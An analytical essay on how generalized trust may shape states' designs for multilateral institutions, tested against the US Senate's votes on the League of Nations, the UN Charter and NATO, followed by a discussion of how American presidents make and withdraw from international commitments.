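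If less trusting people tend to be on the political right, Republicans should on average be warier of multilateral commitments than Democrats, with liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats as exceptions. In *Trusters Cooperate, Except When They Don't*, Neack (2013) infers that American commitment to multilateralism will come and go depending on which party holds the White House.

The last step is from party to design, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose a state would need help from at least three partners in a war. A trusting leader thinks that each partner has an 80% chance of keeping its promise to help, and a 2% chance of dragging the group into a needless war. A distrustful leader in the same position puts these chances at 30% and 20%. If the partners act independently of each other, the two leaders will estimate the following:

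| | Three partners | Six partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting leader: chance of enough help | 51% | 98% |
| Trusting leader: risk of entrapment | 6% | 11% |
| Distrustful leader: chance of enough help | 3% | 26% |
| Distrustful leader: risk of entrapment | 49% | 74% |

Three more partners add 47 points of protection and only about 5 points of risk for the trusting leader, but 23 points of protection and 25 points of risk for the distrustful leader. The trusting leader therefore has good reason to want a large organisation with binding obligations. Vetoes and escape clauses would make the other members' help, which this leader is counting on, less certain. The distrustful leader expects little help anyway, so a veto or a right to leave gives up almost nothing and removes a serious danger.

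Rational institutionalists expect something different. Large groups are harder to monitor, so a state that wants binding obligations should want few members, or else a strong central authority. If it can have neither, it should fall back on vetoes and escape clauses. These are the main points on which the two theories disagree:

| Question | Rational institutionalists | Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Should leaders in the same position want the same design? | Broadly yes | No, because trust varies between people |
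| How many members should a binding organisation have? | Few | Trusting leaders want many; distrustful leaders prefer a few proven friends |
| How much central enforcement should it have? | More where distrust is greater | Trusting leaders see less need for it; distrustful leaders think it necessary but will not submit to it |
| Who wants vetoes and escape clauses? | Any state in a large organisation without central enforcement | Mainly distrustful leaders |

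The finished text of a treaty is a poor test of these theories. A trusting president may add vetoes and escape clauses to win votes from distrustful senators, and the result will look like the fallback that rational institutionalists predict. Comparing what different people asked for before they compromised is a better test. Rathbun therefore studies arguments among Americans, who faced the same foreign threats and had much the same information.

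A rational institutionalist could accept differences of this kind. Kydd's theory of reassurance, for example, takes each side's starting level of trust as given and explains how it changes. Generalized trust could explain where that starting level comes from. Rathbun's own view allows for this, since he thinks leaders pursue the national interest strategically but begin with different beliefs. He also accepts that evidence about a particular state could move all of their beliefs in the same direction.

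### Is it really trust?

Rathbun's argument would be circular if he inferred President Woodrow Wilson's trust from his wish to join the League and then used that trust to explain his support for it. To avoid this, he uses three kinds of evidence. He looks for general statements about human nature, such as Wilson's private advice to his daughter that most people are fundamentally good. He checks whether people who fear entrapment also fear abandonment and free-riding, because these fears would be more closely linked if they came from a general outlook than from the situation. As an indirect measure of trust, he also uses scores that place members of Congress on a left–right scale based on their recorded votes.

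In ninety Senate votes on the League, the correlation between these scores and support for Wilson's position was very high, at 0.83, but much of it reflects the distance between the parties. Among Democrats alone the correlation was 0.42, and among Republicans 0.18. Many other things separated the parties, including loyalty to a Democratic president. The Republican figure rises to 0.49 without seven isolationists, whom Rathbun says all analysts regard as different from the rest of the party. But removing them could raise the correlation only if they were fairly liberal for Republicans and still opposed the League, which is hard for the theory to explain. Scores of this type also usually draw on votes about foreign as well as domestic policy, so the League votes may have influenced the scores that are meant to explain them.

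Ideology may also stand in for beliefs other than trust, such as an attachment to national sovereignty. Rathbun's best reply is that in the 1945 debate on the United Nations, three of the four most liberal Republican senators talked about cooperation much as Democrats did. Party loyalty cannot explain that, but other beliefs that liberals share might.

The Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg is a similarly ambiguous case. He was more suspicious of the Soviet Union than most Democrats were, yet he defended a veto that would also protect the Soviets. Rathbun concludes that Vandenberg's general distrust outweighed his distrust of one country, but a senator who simply valued American independence might also have defended the veto.

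According to Ruggie, Wilson was not prepared to accept specific and automatic military obligations, while his chief opponent, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, favored a stronger and more specific guarantee to France. Lodge objected mainly to permanent, universal promises. This fits Rathbun's view that distrustful leaders prefer partners they already know. It also means that leaders who are reluctant to make open-ended promises may still be willing to make strong ones.

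### Trust between allies and trust between enemies

Rathbun studies organisations with many members, most of them friendly or of uncertain reliability. An arms control partner is more often a single rival that intelligence agencies have watched for decades. Generalized trust should matter most when leaders know little about a partner, and Rathbun accepts that a generally trusting leader may still distrust a particular state. His theory may therefore be less useful for predicting who will sign an agreement with an enemy.

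Laboratory evidence on how much trust matters between states is mixed. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) analysed 212 results and found that trust predicts cooperation more strongly when the players' interests conflict more, which would make it especially important between rivals. But trust predicted cooperation less well between groups than between individuals, so it may matter less between governments, which act for groups.

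One measure of conflict in a prisoner's dilemma is the payoff for mutual cooperation minus the payoff for mutual refusal, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A low number means sharp conflict. The prisoner's dilemma in the first section scores (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 0), or 0.25. Early warning that raises the worst payoff from 0 to 1 increases the score to 0.33. If a quick response to cheating also cuts the best payoff from 4 to 3.5, the score rises to 0.4. As the score rises, cooperation should depend less on how trusting the players are. If this carries over to states, a leader's disposition matters less when an institution has good monitoring and penalties, and generalized trust matters most when it has neither.

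Rathbun concedes that cooperation inside an institution can deepen trust that already exists. He also agrees that vulnerability affects the design of institutions, whatever leaders believe about other states. A small state, for example, may want binding guarantees simply because it cannot defend itself.

Other scholars see trust as part of a relationship. Aaron Hoffman writes of "fiduciary trust", in which one party believes the other has a duty to honour its confidence. Constructivists, who study how states' shared ideas and practices shape their interests, might reject the question of which comes first. Ruggie takes a constructivist line when he says that states in a collective security system make an attack on one into an attack on all by treating it as one.

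In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that two leaders who meet face to face can form a bond in which each comes to value the other's security. Both must first be open to the idea that the other is acting out of fear. Wheeler distinguishes this bond from "calculative" trust, which rests on weighing risks. At full strength, the bond makes leaders stop calculating the risk of betrayal, and they can then read each other's peaceful signals correctly.

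Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) discussed the book with Wheeler in *Roundtable XI-4*. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein pointed out that only one of his three cases, the American and Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, produced both a bond and an agreement. She also argued that bonding is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but their countries made a lasting peace after Sadat visited Israel in 1977. President Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong-un expressed great confidence in each other, but their second summit ended without an agreement.

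Wheeler replied that Begin did not take Sadat's visit as proof of peaceful intent, and that peace required American mediation. This defends his claim about reading signals but concedes that enemies can reach an agreement without a personal bond. He said there was too little private evidence to know what either Trump or Kim believed, and that one or both might have been faking the bond to extract concessions. He also acknowledged that bonding and calculation can coexist. George H. W. Bush left his 1989 summit with Gorbachev thinking well of him, but in the following months still worried that Gorbachev might use force in the Baltic republics.

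Keren Yarhi-Milo, another participant in the roundtable, objected that Wheeler does not explain how trust spreads from two leaders to the rest of their governments. In Wheeler's own case of India and Pakistan, for example, prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif came to trust each other after meeting in Lahore, but Pakistan's military leaders, who had not taken part in forming that bond, sabotaged the rapprochement.

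## Why did the US Senate reject the League of Nations but accept the UN and NATO?

A president who trusts foreign governments still has to persuade senators who may not trust them. Woodrow Wilson never won the two-thirds Senate vote he needed to join the League of Nations. Harry Truman easily won Senate approval for the United Nations (UN) in 1945 and for the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, in 1949.

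| Date | Text before the Senate | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty of Versailles, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | The same text, second vote | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty of Versailles, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | Treaty of Versailles, with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| 28 July 1945 | UN Charter | 89 | 2 | 61 |
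| 21 July 1949 | North Atlantic Treaty | 82 | 13 | 64 |

Rathbun attributes this record to generalized trust, which he thinks Democrats had more of than Republicans. In his account, the UN's planners weakened its promises until Republicans would accept them. The competing explanations are Wilson's mistakes, party rivalry, the Soviet threat, American power, and Congress's wish to control decisions about war.

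### The League and Article X

At the Paris peace conference, Wilson helped write the League's constitution, the Covenant, which became part of the Treaty of Versailles with Germany. Under Article X, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. They would work out case by case what each should contribute. Members also agreed to try peaceful procedures before going to war over a dispute, and any that broke this rule faced automatic economic sanctions from all the others.

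Wilson delivered the treaty to the Senate in person on 10 July 1919. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Republican majority and chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, particularly objected to Article X. He thought it required every member to aid any other that was attacked. When the committee questioned Wilson at the White House in August, Senator Warren Harding asked what use the guarantee was if it was only a moral obligation. Wilson replied that a moral obligation was more binding than a legal one.

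Most Democrats backed Wilson. Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* divides his opponents into Irreconcilables, who rejected the League on any terms, and Reservationists, led by Lodge, who would join it on conditions. Lodge's final list had fourteen reservations. The most important one freed the United States from any obligation to defend another country unless Congress voted to do so in that case. Others denied the League authority over domestic matters and anything related to the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing American policy against European interference in the Western Hemisphere.

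The Covenant allowed a member to leave after two years' notice if it had met its obligations. One reservation made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met them, and let Congress withdraw by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. The Senate adopted it by 50 votes to 35 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*). But senators rejected, by 56 to 36, a reservation that would have let the United States withhold any question it thought affected its honour or interests (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 110*). The resolution printed under Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, also made ratification conditional on at least three of the four main Allied powers formally accepting the American terms.

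Teaching American History notes that Wilson urged Democratic senators to vote against any version with reservations. On 19 November, Democrats and Irreconcilables defeated Lodge's version, which included them. Democrats then spent several hours trying to win over the milder Reservationists, according to *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, but a second vote on the same text also failed. The Reservationists and Irreconcilables then defeated the treaty without reservations. Few senators voted for both versions, so roughly three-quarters of the Senate voted to join the League on some terms.

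The Senate tried again in March 1920 with revised reservations, and this time many Democrats ignored Wilson. Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* gives the result as 49 to 35, a majority of 58% but seven votes short of two-thirds.

Rathbun argues that the League's supporters and opponents disagreed about how other states would behave. Wilson said privately that members would rarely refuse to honour the guarantee, and he called the League a "disentangling alliance" that would keep countries out of other people's quarrels. His opponents expected the opposite, and Lodge warned of an army of 500,000 Americans held ready for other nations to use, in a League where the United States would have one vote. Senator Philander Knox preferred to continue the wartime alliance through a permanent consultative committee that would not bind the United States to anything. Lodge, Knox,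 Harding and three other prominent opponents were among the fifteen most conservative Republicans on the voting scores that Rathbun uses as an indirect measure of trust.

These senators complained that the League had too little force behind it and also that it asked too much of its members. Rathbun's theory predicts that distrustful people will make both complaints. The senators could also have been using them as a debating tactic, since calling the League both useless and dangerous could appeal to different audiences. But Rathbun finds that Lodge held a similarly dark view of the world long before he became a leading politician, which makes it harder to dismiss his pessimism as a tactic.

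### A UN Charter written for the Senate

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the main wartime allies to police the world together. He left most of the planning to the State Department, where Secretary of State Cordell Hull and his aide Leo Pasvolsky believed in Wilson's kind of collective security. Hull had been the tenth most liberal member of the Senate.

Their first draft was in some ways stronger than the Covenant. It required a council to "apply all the measures necessary" to restore the peace if a state threatened it and refused to back down. A decision would need the votes of two-thirds of the council, including three of the four great powers, so the other three powers could outvote the United States on the use of force.

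In autumn 1943, Republican leaders met at Mackinac Island, Michigan, to settle their position. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who drafted it, doubted that a government's automatic promise to use force would be worth more in a crisis than its conscience. The party endorsed only "responsible participation" in an organisation of sovereign nations. It sidelined three politicians who wanted to pool sovereignty, and Rathbun notes that these were by far the party's most liberal members.

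The administration then gave the great powers a veto over enforcement and dropped the automatic guarantee. Hull wrote in his memoirs that the veto had disappointed him but that he knew Congress would not approve the organisation without one. Officials also discussed whether a great power should be able to veto action in its own disputes. One of them, Isaiah Bowman, admitted to a British colleague that they had thought only of the Senate and never discussed the effect on the Commonwealth or Latin America.

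The Soviet Union insisted on that wider veto. Under the final compromise, a permanent member can block enforcement against itself, but not attempts to settle its own disputes peacefully. Vandenberg saw the irony that a wider veto would make it harder for the organisation to involve the United States in anything against its will. He also wanted the Charter to mention a right to withdraw, while Britain wanted to forbid withdrawal. The American delegation left withdrawal out of the Charter and told the Senate that members could leave anyway.

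Senators were involved in the UN Charter well before they voted on it. Hull showed the 1944 draft to a bipartisan group of them, and Vandenberg served on the American delegation that completed the Charter in San Francisco. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* describes him and the Republican adviser John Foster Dulles as invaluable in the negotiations. Truman brought the Charter to the Senate on 2 July 1945, and the Senate approved it 26 days later. It had taken the Senate more than four months to reach its first votes on the League.

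The Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2, with only William Langer of North Dakota and Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota voting no (Congressional Record, 1945). Colleagues of the five absent senators announced that Hiram Johnson of California would have voted against and the other four in favour, which would have made the vote 93 to 3. According to the Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945), the 89 supporters were 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive.

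Rathbun accepts that he can't learn how the parties differed from such a lopsided vote, so he examines the speeches. He finds that only Republicans praised the Charter for preserving American sovereignty, while almost everyone who regretted the veto was a Democrat. The clearest exception was Styles Bridges, a conservative Republican, who said the founders would never have accepted a constitution that gave a few states a veto over the rest.

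Sorting speeches this way leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. The drafting history is better evidence. It shows that Democratic officials privately asked for a stronger organisation before they had consulted the Senate much, then gave up parts of it to win Republican votes.

### NATO and the choice of response

Senators set some of the terms for NATO before the negotiators had a treaty. In the Vandenberg Resolution of 11 June 1948, the U.S. Senate (1948) advised the president to associate the country with regional defence arrangements "by constitutional process". These arrangements had to rest on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid" and had to affect American security. The self-help and mutual aid condition protected against allies who might leave their defence to the United States, and the security condition against obligations in places that mattered little to it.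 The Gisborne Herald's *Regional Alliances Approved by American Senate* (1948) reported that the resolution did not bind the administration and offered no immediate backing to the alliance that Western European states had already formed.

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. Under Article 5, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", so it can choose how to help and whether to use armed force. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, so the US Congress could claim its usual part in a decision to go to war.

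The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions* lists the main issues in the debate as Congress's war powers, the meaning of Article 5, and the treaty's link to a planned military aid programme. The Senate defeated three reservations, including one from Senator Arthur Watkins that nearly copied Lodge's reservation on Article X. It would have declared that the United States had no obligation to help an ally unless Congress decided to do so in that particular case. The Senate then approved the treaty, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes as the country's first peacetime military alliance outside the Western Hemisphere.

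In his 2012 book, Rathbun argues that Democrats also supported a genuinely multilateral NATO more than Republicans did, and that the post-war bipartisan consensus is a myth. The final vote partly supports this, since eleven of the thirteen senators who opposed the treaty were Republicans. But about three-quarters of the Republicans who voted supported it, so "myth" seems too strong a word for the consensus on whether to join. The word may be fairer for the idea that the parties agreed on what kind of promise to make.

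The Republican senator Robert Taft is an example of this disagreement. In a speech reproduced in *Seventy-Four Years Ago—Robert A. Taft Opposes NATO Treaty Ratification* (2023), he said he had wanted to let Russia know that an attack on Western Europe would bring the United States into the war, but he voted against the NATO treaty. Time reported that he suggested instead extending the Monroe Doctrine to Western Europe, an American declaration that the United States could change without anyone else's consent. Taft and Kenneth Wherry, who also tried to attach a reservation to the treaty, had both voted for the UN Charter. One likely reason for the difference is that the United States could veto UN action but not its obligation to a NATO ally.

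Taft and the treaty's supporters agreed that the United States should deter the Soviet Union, so the Soviet threat cannot explain their disagreement. This makes the case useful for testing Rathbun's theory, though it is imperfect because Taft also objected to the military aid. *Atlantic Pact Is Ratified by the U.S. Senate; Big Majority* quotes him calling the treaty and the arms together "a programme for war".

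### Was it Wilson's fault?

Wilson's conduct explains the vote of March 1920 better than generalized trust does. If seven senators had changed sides, the result would have been 56 to 28, exactly the required two-thirds. Democrats following Wilson cast well over seven of the 35 votes against. These Democrats were some of the most trusting senators by Rathbun's own measure, and the simplest explanation for their votes against joining the League is loyalty to the president.

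This also makes the high correlation Rathbun found between liberalism and League votes weaker evidence, because the correlation measures agreement with Wilson. A Democrat who obeyed Wilson's instruction to defeat the amended treaty was agreeing with him, even though his vote had the same effect as an Irreconcilable's.

Rathbun could reply that Wilson refused to compromise because he trusted other states and wanted a binding promise among them. That explains why he valued Article X, but not why he preferred no American membership to membership under Lodge's terms, especially when he had told senators that the obligation was only moral and that members would decide their contributions case by case.

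Wilson's illness probably mattered too, though it is harder to say how much. A serious stroke in the autumn of 1919 ended his public campaign for the treaty and left him less able to bargain. A healthier Wilson might have made a deal, but he had made some of his mistakes before the stroke. He took no senators to Paris, even though the Republicans had just won control of the Senate and he would need many of their votes.

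That choice also made party rivalry worse. Republicans had no part in writing the text, so a successful League would have been a Democratic achievement. Rivalry alone does not explain why Republicans later behaved differently. In June 1948, five months before a presidential election, they controlled the Senate and still passed a resolution that helped Truman negotiate an alliance. By then Vandenberg and his colleagues could claim part of the credit. Early consultation seems to have reduced what Republicans could gain politically by rejecting an agreement, and Wilson could have tried it in 1919.

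### The Soviet threat and American power

In the 1945 debate on the UN Charter, senators talked more about the last war than about the Soviet threat. Olin Johnston, a South Carolina Democrat, said that there would have been no Second World War if the United States had joined the League. He was probably too confident, but many senators plainly did not want to be responsible for a second failure. Some who disliked parts of the Charter said they would vote for it anyway. The Soviet threat cannot explain the vote, because the Soviet Union was still an ally and the Charter gave it a veto.

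The Soviet threat was probably the main reason the Senate's position had changed by 1949. It gave the United States and Western Europe a shared interest, so they needed less trust in each other, and it made staying out more dangerous. A lasting difference in outlook between liberals and conservatives can explain why Republicans resisted more than Democrats, but it cannot explain on its own why most Republicans accepted a defence commitment in 1949 when most had insisted on removing one thirty years earlier. Their shift requires a cause that changed over those years, as both the threat and the wording of the treaty did.

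American power only partly explains the Senate's decisions. The political scientist David Lake argues that after the First World War the United States could still manage alone, because the oceans protected it and nobody had the technology to overcome them. This helps to explain why membership in the League seemed optional. American strength in 1945 also helps to explain why other governments accepted terms that the Senate wanted. But it does not explain why Hull and Vandenberg wanted different organisations, because Americans of both parties lived in the same powerful country.

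Any great power might want a veto, whether or not its leaders were trusting. Rathbun concedes that by the end the veto had more than one sufficient cause, because the Soviet Union insisted on it and the Senate would not have approved the Charter without it. He claims only that American planners first accepted the veto to satisfy senators, before they knew how far the Soviet Union would push for one.

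### Who would decide on war?

Many senators wanted to protect Congress's power to decide when Americans fight. This motive is easy to confuse with distrust of other states, since both lead to demands that the country stay free to refuse to fight. But a senator who fears only foreign governments can be satisfied if the president makes that decision, while one who is protecting Congress's power will want Congress to make it.

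The 1919 reservation on withdrawal suggests that war powers mattered in their own right. It would have let Congress take the United States out of the League against the president's wishes. Senators who worried only that other members would cheat would have had little reason to demand that power.

The same concern came up in 1945. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements in which members place troops at the Security Council's disposal. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945) reported that some senators thought each agreement should require a two-thirds vote. The day before the vote on the Charter, Truman sent a message from Potsdam promising to submit any such agreement to both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation. Scott Lucas, an Illinois Democrat, welcomed this because it meant that a president could not commit troops by executive agreement. Truman's promise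 reassured senators about their own government, though it gave them no new information about foreign ones. Democrats shared the concern, so it cannot have come only from Republican distrust.

War powers also help explain why senators adopted Lodge's reservation in 1919 but rejected Watkins's nearly identical one in 1949. The 1919 treaty did not clearly protect Congress's role, while Articles 5 and 11 of the North Atlantic Treaty already left room for it. An explicit statement in 1949 would therefore have added little protection, and it might have encouraged the Soviet Union to think that the United States would not fight.

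This explanation has limits too. Lodge's version of the Versailles treaty would have protected Congress's powers, but it still failed because Wilson's supporters and the Irreconcilables both voted against it. Concern for those powers also cannot explain why some senators wanted the Monroe Doctrine outside the League's reach, or why Taft wanted a unilateral declaration instead of an alliance.

### What generalized trust adds

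Generalized trust is most useful for explaining what people asked for before they had to compromise. Wilson and Hull's planners wanted large organisations with strong promises and few ways out. Lodge, Knox, Vandenberg and Taft wanted to rely on fewer partners or keep more freedom to refuse. The foreign threat, the country's power and the Constitution were the same for both groups, so they cannot explain the difference, though attachment to national sovereignty might.

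The theory is also harder to apply to opponents who do not fit on a left–right scale. Hiram Johnson was a well-known progressive and had been an Irreconcilable in 1919. Langer said he was defending the common people, and feared that the Charter would mean conscription, more wars, and the enslavement of millions from Poland to India. Both men distrusted international organisations, but not for the conservative reasons that Rathbun emphasises.

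The theory explains the final votes less well. Wilson's tactics and the two-thirds rule did more to decide the March 1920 vote on the League. In 1945, the memory of the war and the concessions already in the UN Charter made a large majority likely. In 1949, the Soviet threat did most to make an alliance acceptable, while Article 5 of the NATO treaty let each member choose its response to an attack, which addressed both the fear of entrapment and the wish to protect Congress's authority.

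NATO was closer to what Lodge had wanted than to what Wilson had. It covered one region and a few mostly familiar partners, and each member could choose its own response to an attack. Rathbun's theory predicts that distrustful politicians will find this kind of promise easier to accept, but anyone who thought the United States most needed to defend Western Europe would also have found it easier to accept.

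## Who can commit the United States, and who can end the commitment?

The League Covenant, the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty all went to the Senate, but most American promises to other countries never do. A president can commit the country by a treaty, by an agreement that Congress approves in a statute, by an agreement on his own authority, or by a political commitment with no legal force. These routes need very different amounts of domestic support, and some are easier for a later president to abandon.

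### Four ways to make a promise

A treaty needs the broadest support, since 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate consents by passing a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The House of Representatives doesn't vote on the treaty. But many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and only Congress can provide money, so a treaty that involves inspections or destroying missiles usually needs the House's support too.

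Congress can instead approve an agreement by statute, which takes a majority in each house and the president's signature. It approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993, after negotiators had finished the text. It can also authorize a president in advance to make certain kinds of agreements. A simple majority is easier to get than two-thirds, but opponents in the Senate can often delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate.

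Presidents also make binding agreements on their own constitutional authority. A recent security agreement with Ukraine is one of these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Supreme Court has upheld some of these agreements, mainly ones that settled financial claims against foreign countries, but it has never clearly defined the limits of this power. A president who makes such an agreement still needs Congress to provide any new money or change the law.

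All three routes create the same obligation abroad, because treaties and executive agreements have equal status under international law (ALI Adviser, *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*). A partner with an executive agreement has as good a legal claim as one with a treaty, but less evidence that anyone besides the president supports the agreement.

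A political commitment creates no legal obligation, though it can deal with very important matters. In June 2026, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war between their countries (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement to end*, 2026). The prime minister of Pakistan, which had mediated, also signed. The State Department reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that such commitments can carry "significant moral and political weight". But a government can usually drop one immediately without breaking international law.

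| Route | Who must agree at home | Binding under international law? | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | Yes | By giving the notice the treaty requires; Congress's role is in dispute |
| Agreement approved by statute | President and a majority of each house | Yes | By giving notice, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
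| Agreement on the president's authority | President | Yes | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | President | No | At once |

### A special rule for arms control

Congress has tried to stop presidents from using the last two routes to give up weapons on their own. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the government from taking on an obligation to limit American forces or weapons in a "militarily significant" way except by treaty or with authority from a further act of Congress.

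Richard Nixon used both permitted routes in 1972. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, to the Senate. A companion agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, and Congress approved it by a joint resolution of both houses.

The rule applies only to obligations, however. When the five-year freeze ran out in October 1977, the American and Soviet governments each announced that they would keep to it while they negotiated a replacement. Jimmy Carter's officials argued that a statement of intention did not oblige the United States to do anything and so needed no vote. In 1991, George H. W. Bush ordered the army's short-range nuclear weapons home from abroad and took similar weapons off surface ships. Gorbachev soon announced comparable cuts. A president can thus reduce the arsenal without Congress, provided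 he does not promise to keep it reduced, but that promise is what a distrustful partner most wants.

### How often presidents use each route

Congress discovered around 1970 that presidents had been making military agreements without its knowledge. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 therefore required the secretary of state to send Congress all binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. In 2022, Congress extended this duty to non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The State Department must now send Congress the texts every month, explain the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

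Congress usually learns of an agreement after it is signed, and receiving a report does not give Congress the power to veto it. The 2022 law also exempts from reporting any non-binding commitments that the armed forces, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities. These might well include some of the commitments that matter most for security.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the reporting system. Its *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. One agreement from 4 November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March 2025. The department justified every non-binding instrument with the same general statement about the president's power over diplomacy.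 It also did not ask other agencies to confirm that they had sent everything, so the true total may be higher. GAO did not count classified agreements.

*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis 2026) notes that 88 of the 311, or 28%, were non-binding. The other 223 were binding, or about 150 a year. Almost all of these must have been executive agreements, because treaties have become rare. Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reports that the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, while Trump submitted only one in the first two years of his first term. The State Department cites statutes more often than any other authority for executive agreements.

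Treaties were already a small minority of international agreements long before this. The ALI Adviser cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, so treaties made up about 6%. Because a fisheries agreement and a nuclear arms treaty each count once, these figures are much better evidence of how the government conducts routine business than of how it makes its largest security commitments.

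### Who decides to leave?

Most security treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events had put the country's supreme interests at risk. Each government could judge this for itself, so the condition did little to prevent withdrawal. The North Atlantic Treaty requires a year's notice but no reasons.

When a president gives proper notice under such a clause, other countries can normally treat it as valid. American law determines whether he needs Congress's permission, but the Constitution contains no rule on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice has changed. In 1798, Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually authorised a president to give notice,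 or approved it afterwards. Presidents began leaving treaties on their own in 1899, and by the end of the twentieth century this was normal.

Supporters of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official, since a president can often fire someone whose appointment needed the Senate's consent. Their opponents compare a treaty to a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. The comparison with statutes is imperfect, because Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto but cannot make a treaty without the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, most scholars of the subject seem to take a middle position, that the president may withdraw without further approval if the treaty allows withdrawal and Congress has not expressly forbidden it.

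The Supreme Court has had one chance to decide whether a president can end a treaty without Congress, and it did not rule on the question. In 1978, Carter announced that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan as he established relations with the People's Republic of China. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled for them, and an appeals court ruled for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought it was a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell, who provided the fifth vote, thought it was too early for a court to intervene because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, he thought, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

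Lower courts have since dismissed similar cases, so presidents have been able to leave treaties without proving that they had the right to. In 2020, Justice Department lawyers went further, advising that the power to leave belongs exclusively to the president and that Congress therefore cannot restrict it, even by passing a law.

### Can Congress keep the country in NATO?

In Section 1250A of its 2023 defence bill, Congress barred the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting or an act of Congress. He may not spend public money on leaving without that approval, and he must tell Congress at least 180 days before acting. If a president obeyed the notice rules in both the statute and the treaty, leaving would take about a year and a half. This seems to be the first American law to forbid a president to leave a treaty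 on his own.

The law may soon be tested. On 1 April 2026, Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from NATO because its European members would not send ships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that experts were unsure whether he could do so alone.

If he tried, opponents would first have to find a person or body with standing to sue, which requires having suffered a specific injury. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of power by Congress as a whole. A suit authorised by the House or Senate would have a better chance. An early version of the law included a way to authorise one, but Congress dropped that part.

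*Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (Brookings, 2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting where lawyers discussed who might sue over a withdrawal. Some Americans work directly for NATO and could lose their jobs, and some companies have contracts with it, though defence contractors may not want to sue the administration. One participant made the more unusual suggestion that 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, might claim that a president who withdrew without their consent had cancelled their votes. But the 2023 law also allows withdrawal by an ordinary act of Congress, so these senators would have to argue that this provision is unconstitutional.

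A court that heard the case might well be less willing than in 1979 to call it a political question. Powell's objection would no longer apply, because Congress has now acted. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled, in a dispute over passports, that deciding whether a president must obey a foreign affairs statute is a normal task for judges. On the merits, courts generally treat a president's power as weakest when he defies Congress, so he would have to show that the Constitution gives the power to him alone. The participants at Brookings found this claim weak, but no court has ruled on it.

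Even a victory in court might not save the alliance. The treaty requires fairly little of the United States in peacetime, so a president could keep the country in the alliance while refusing to fill posts or blocking joint decisions. One participant said that allied governments worry about this more than about formal withdrawal. The statute probably makes leaving slower and politically harder, but it can't create confidence that an American president would come to an ally's defence.

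### The ABM Treaty

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave. He said the treaty belonged to the Cold War and prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that might obtain long-range missiles.

In 2001, Senate Democrats tried to stop President George W. Bush from spending money on missile defense tests that would break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they dropped the proposal after the September 11 attacks. Thirty-two members of the House, led by Dennis Kucinich, later sued over Bush's withdrawal from the treaty. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the withdrawal had taken effect.

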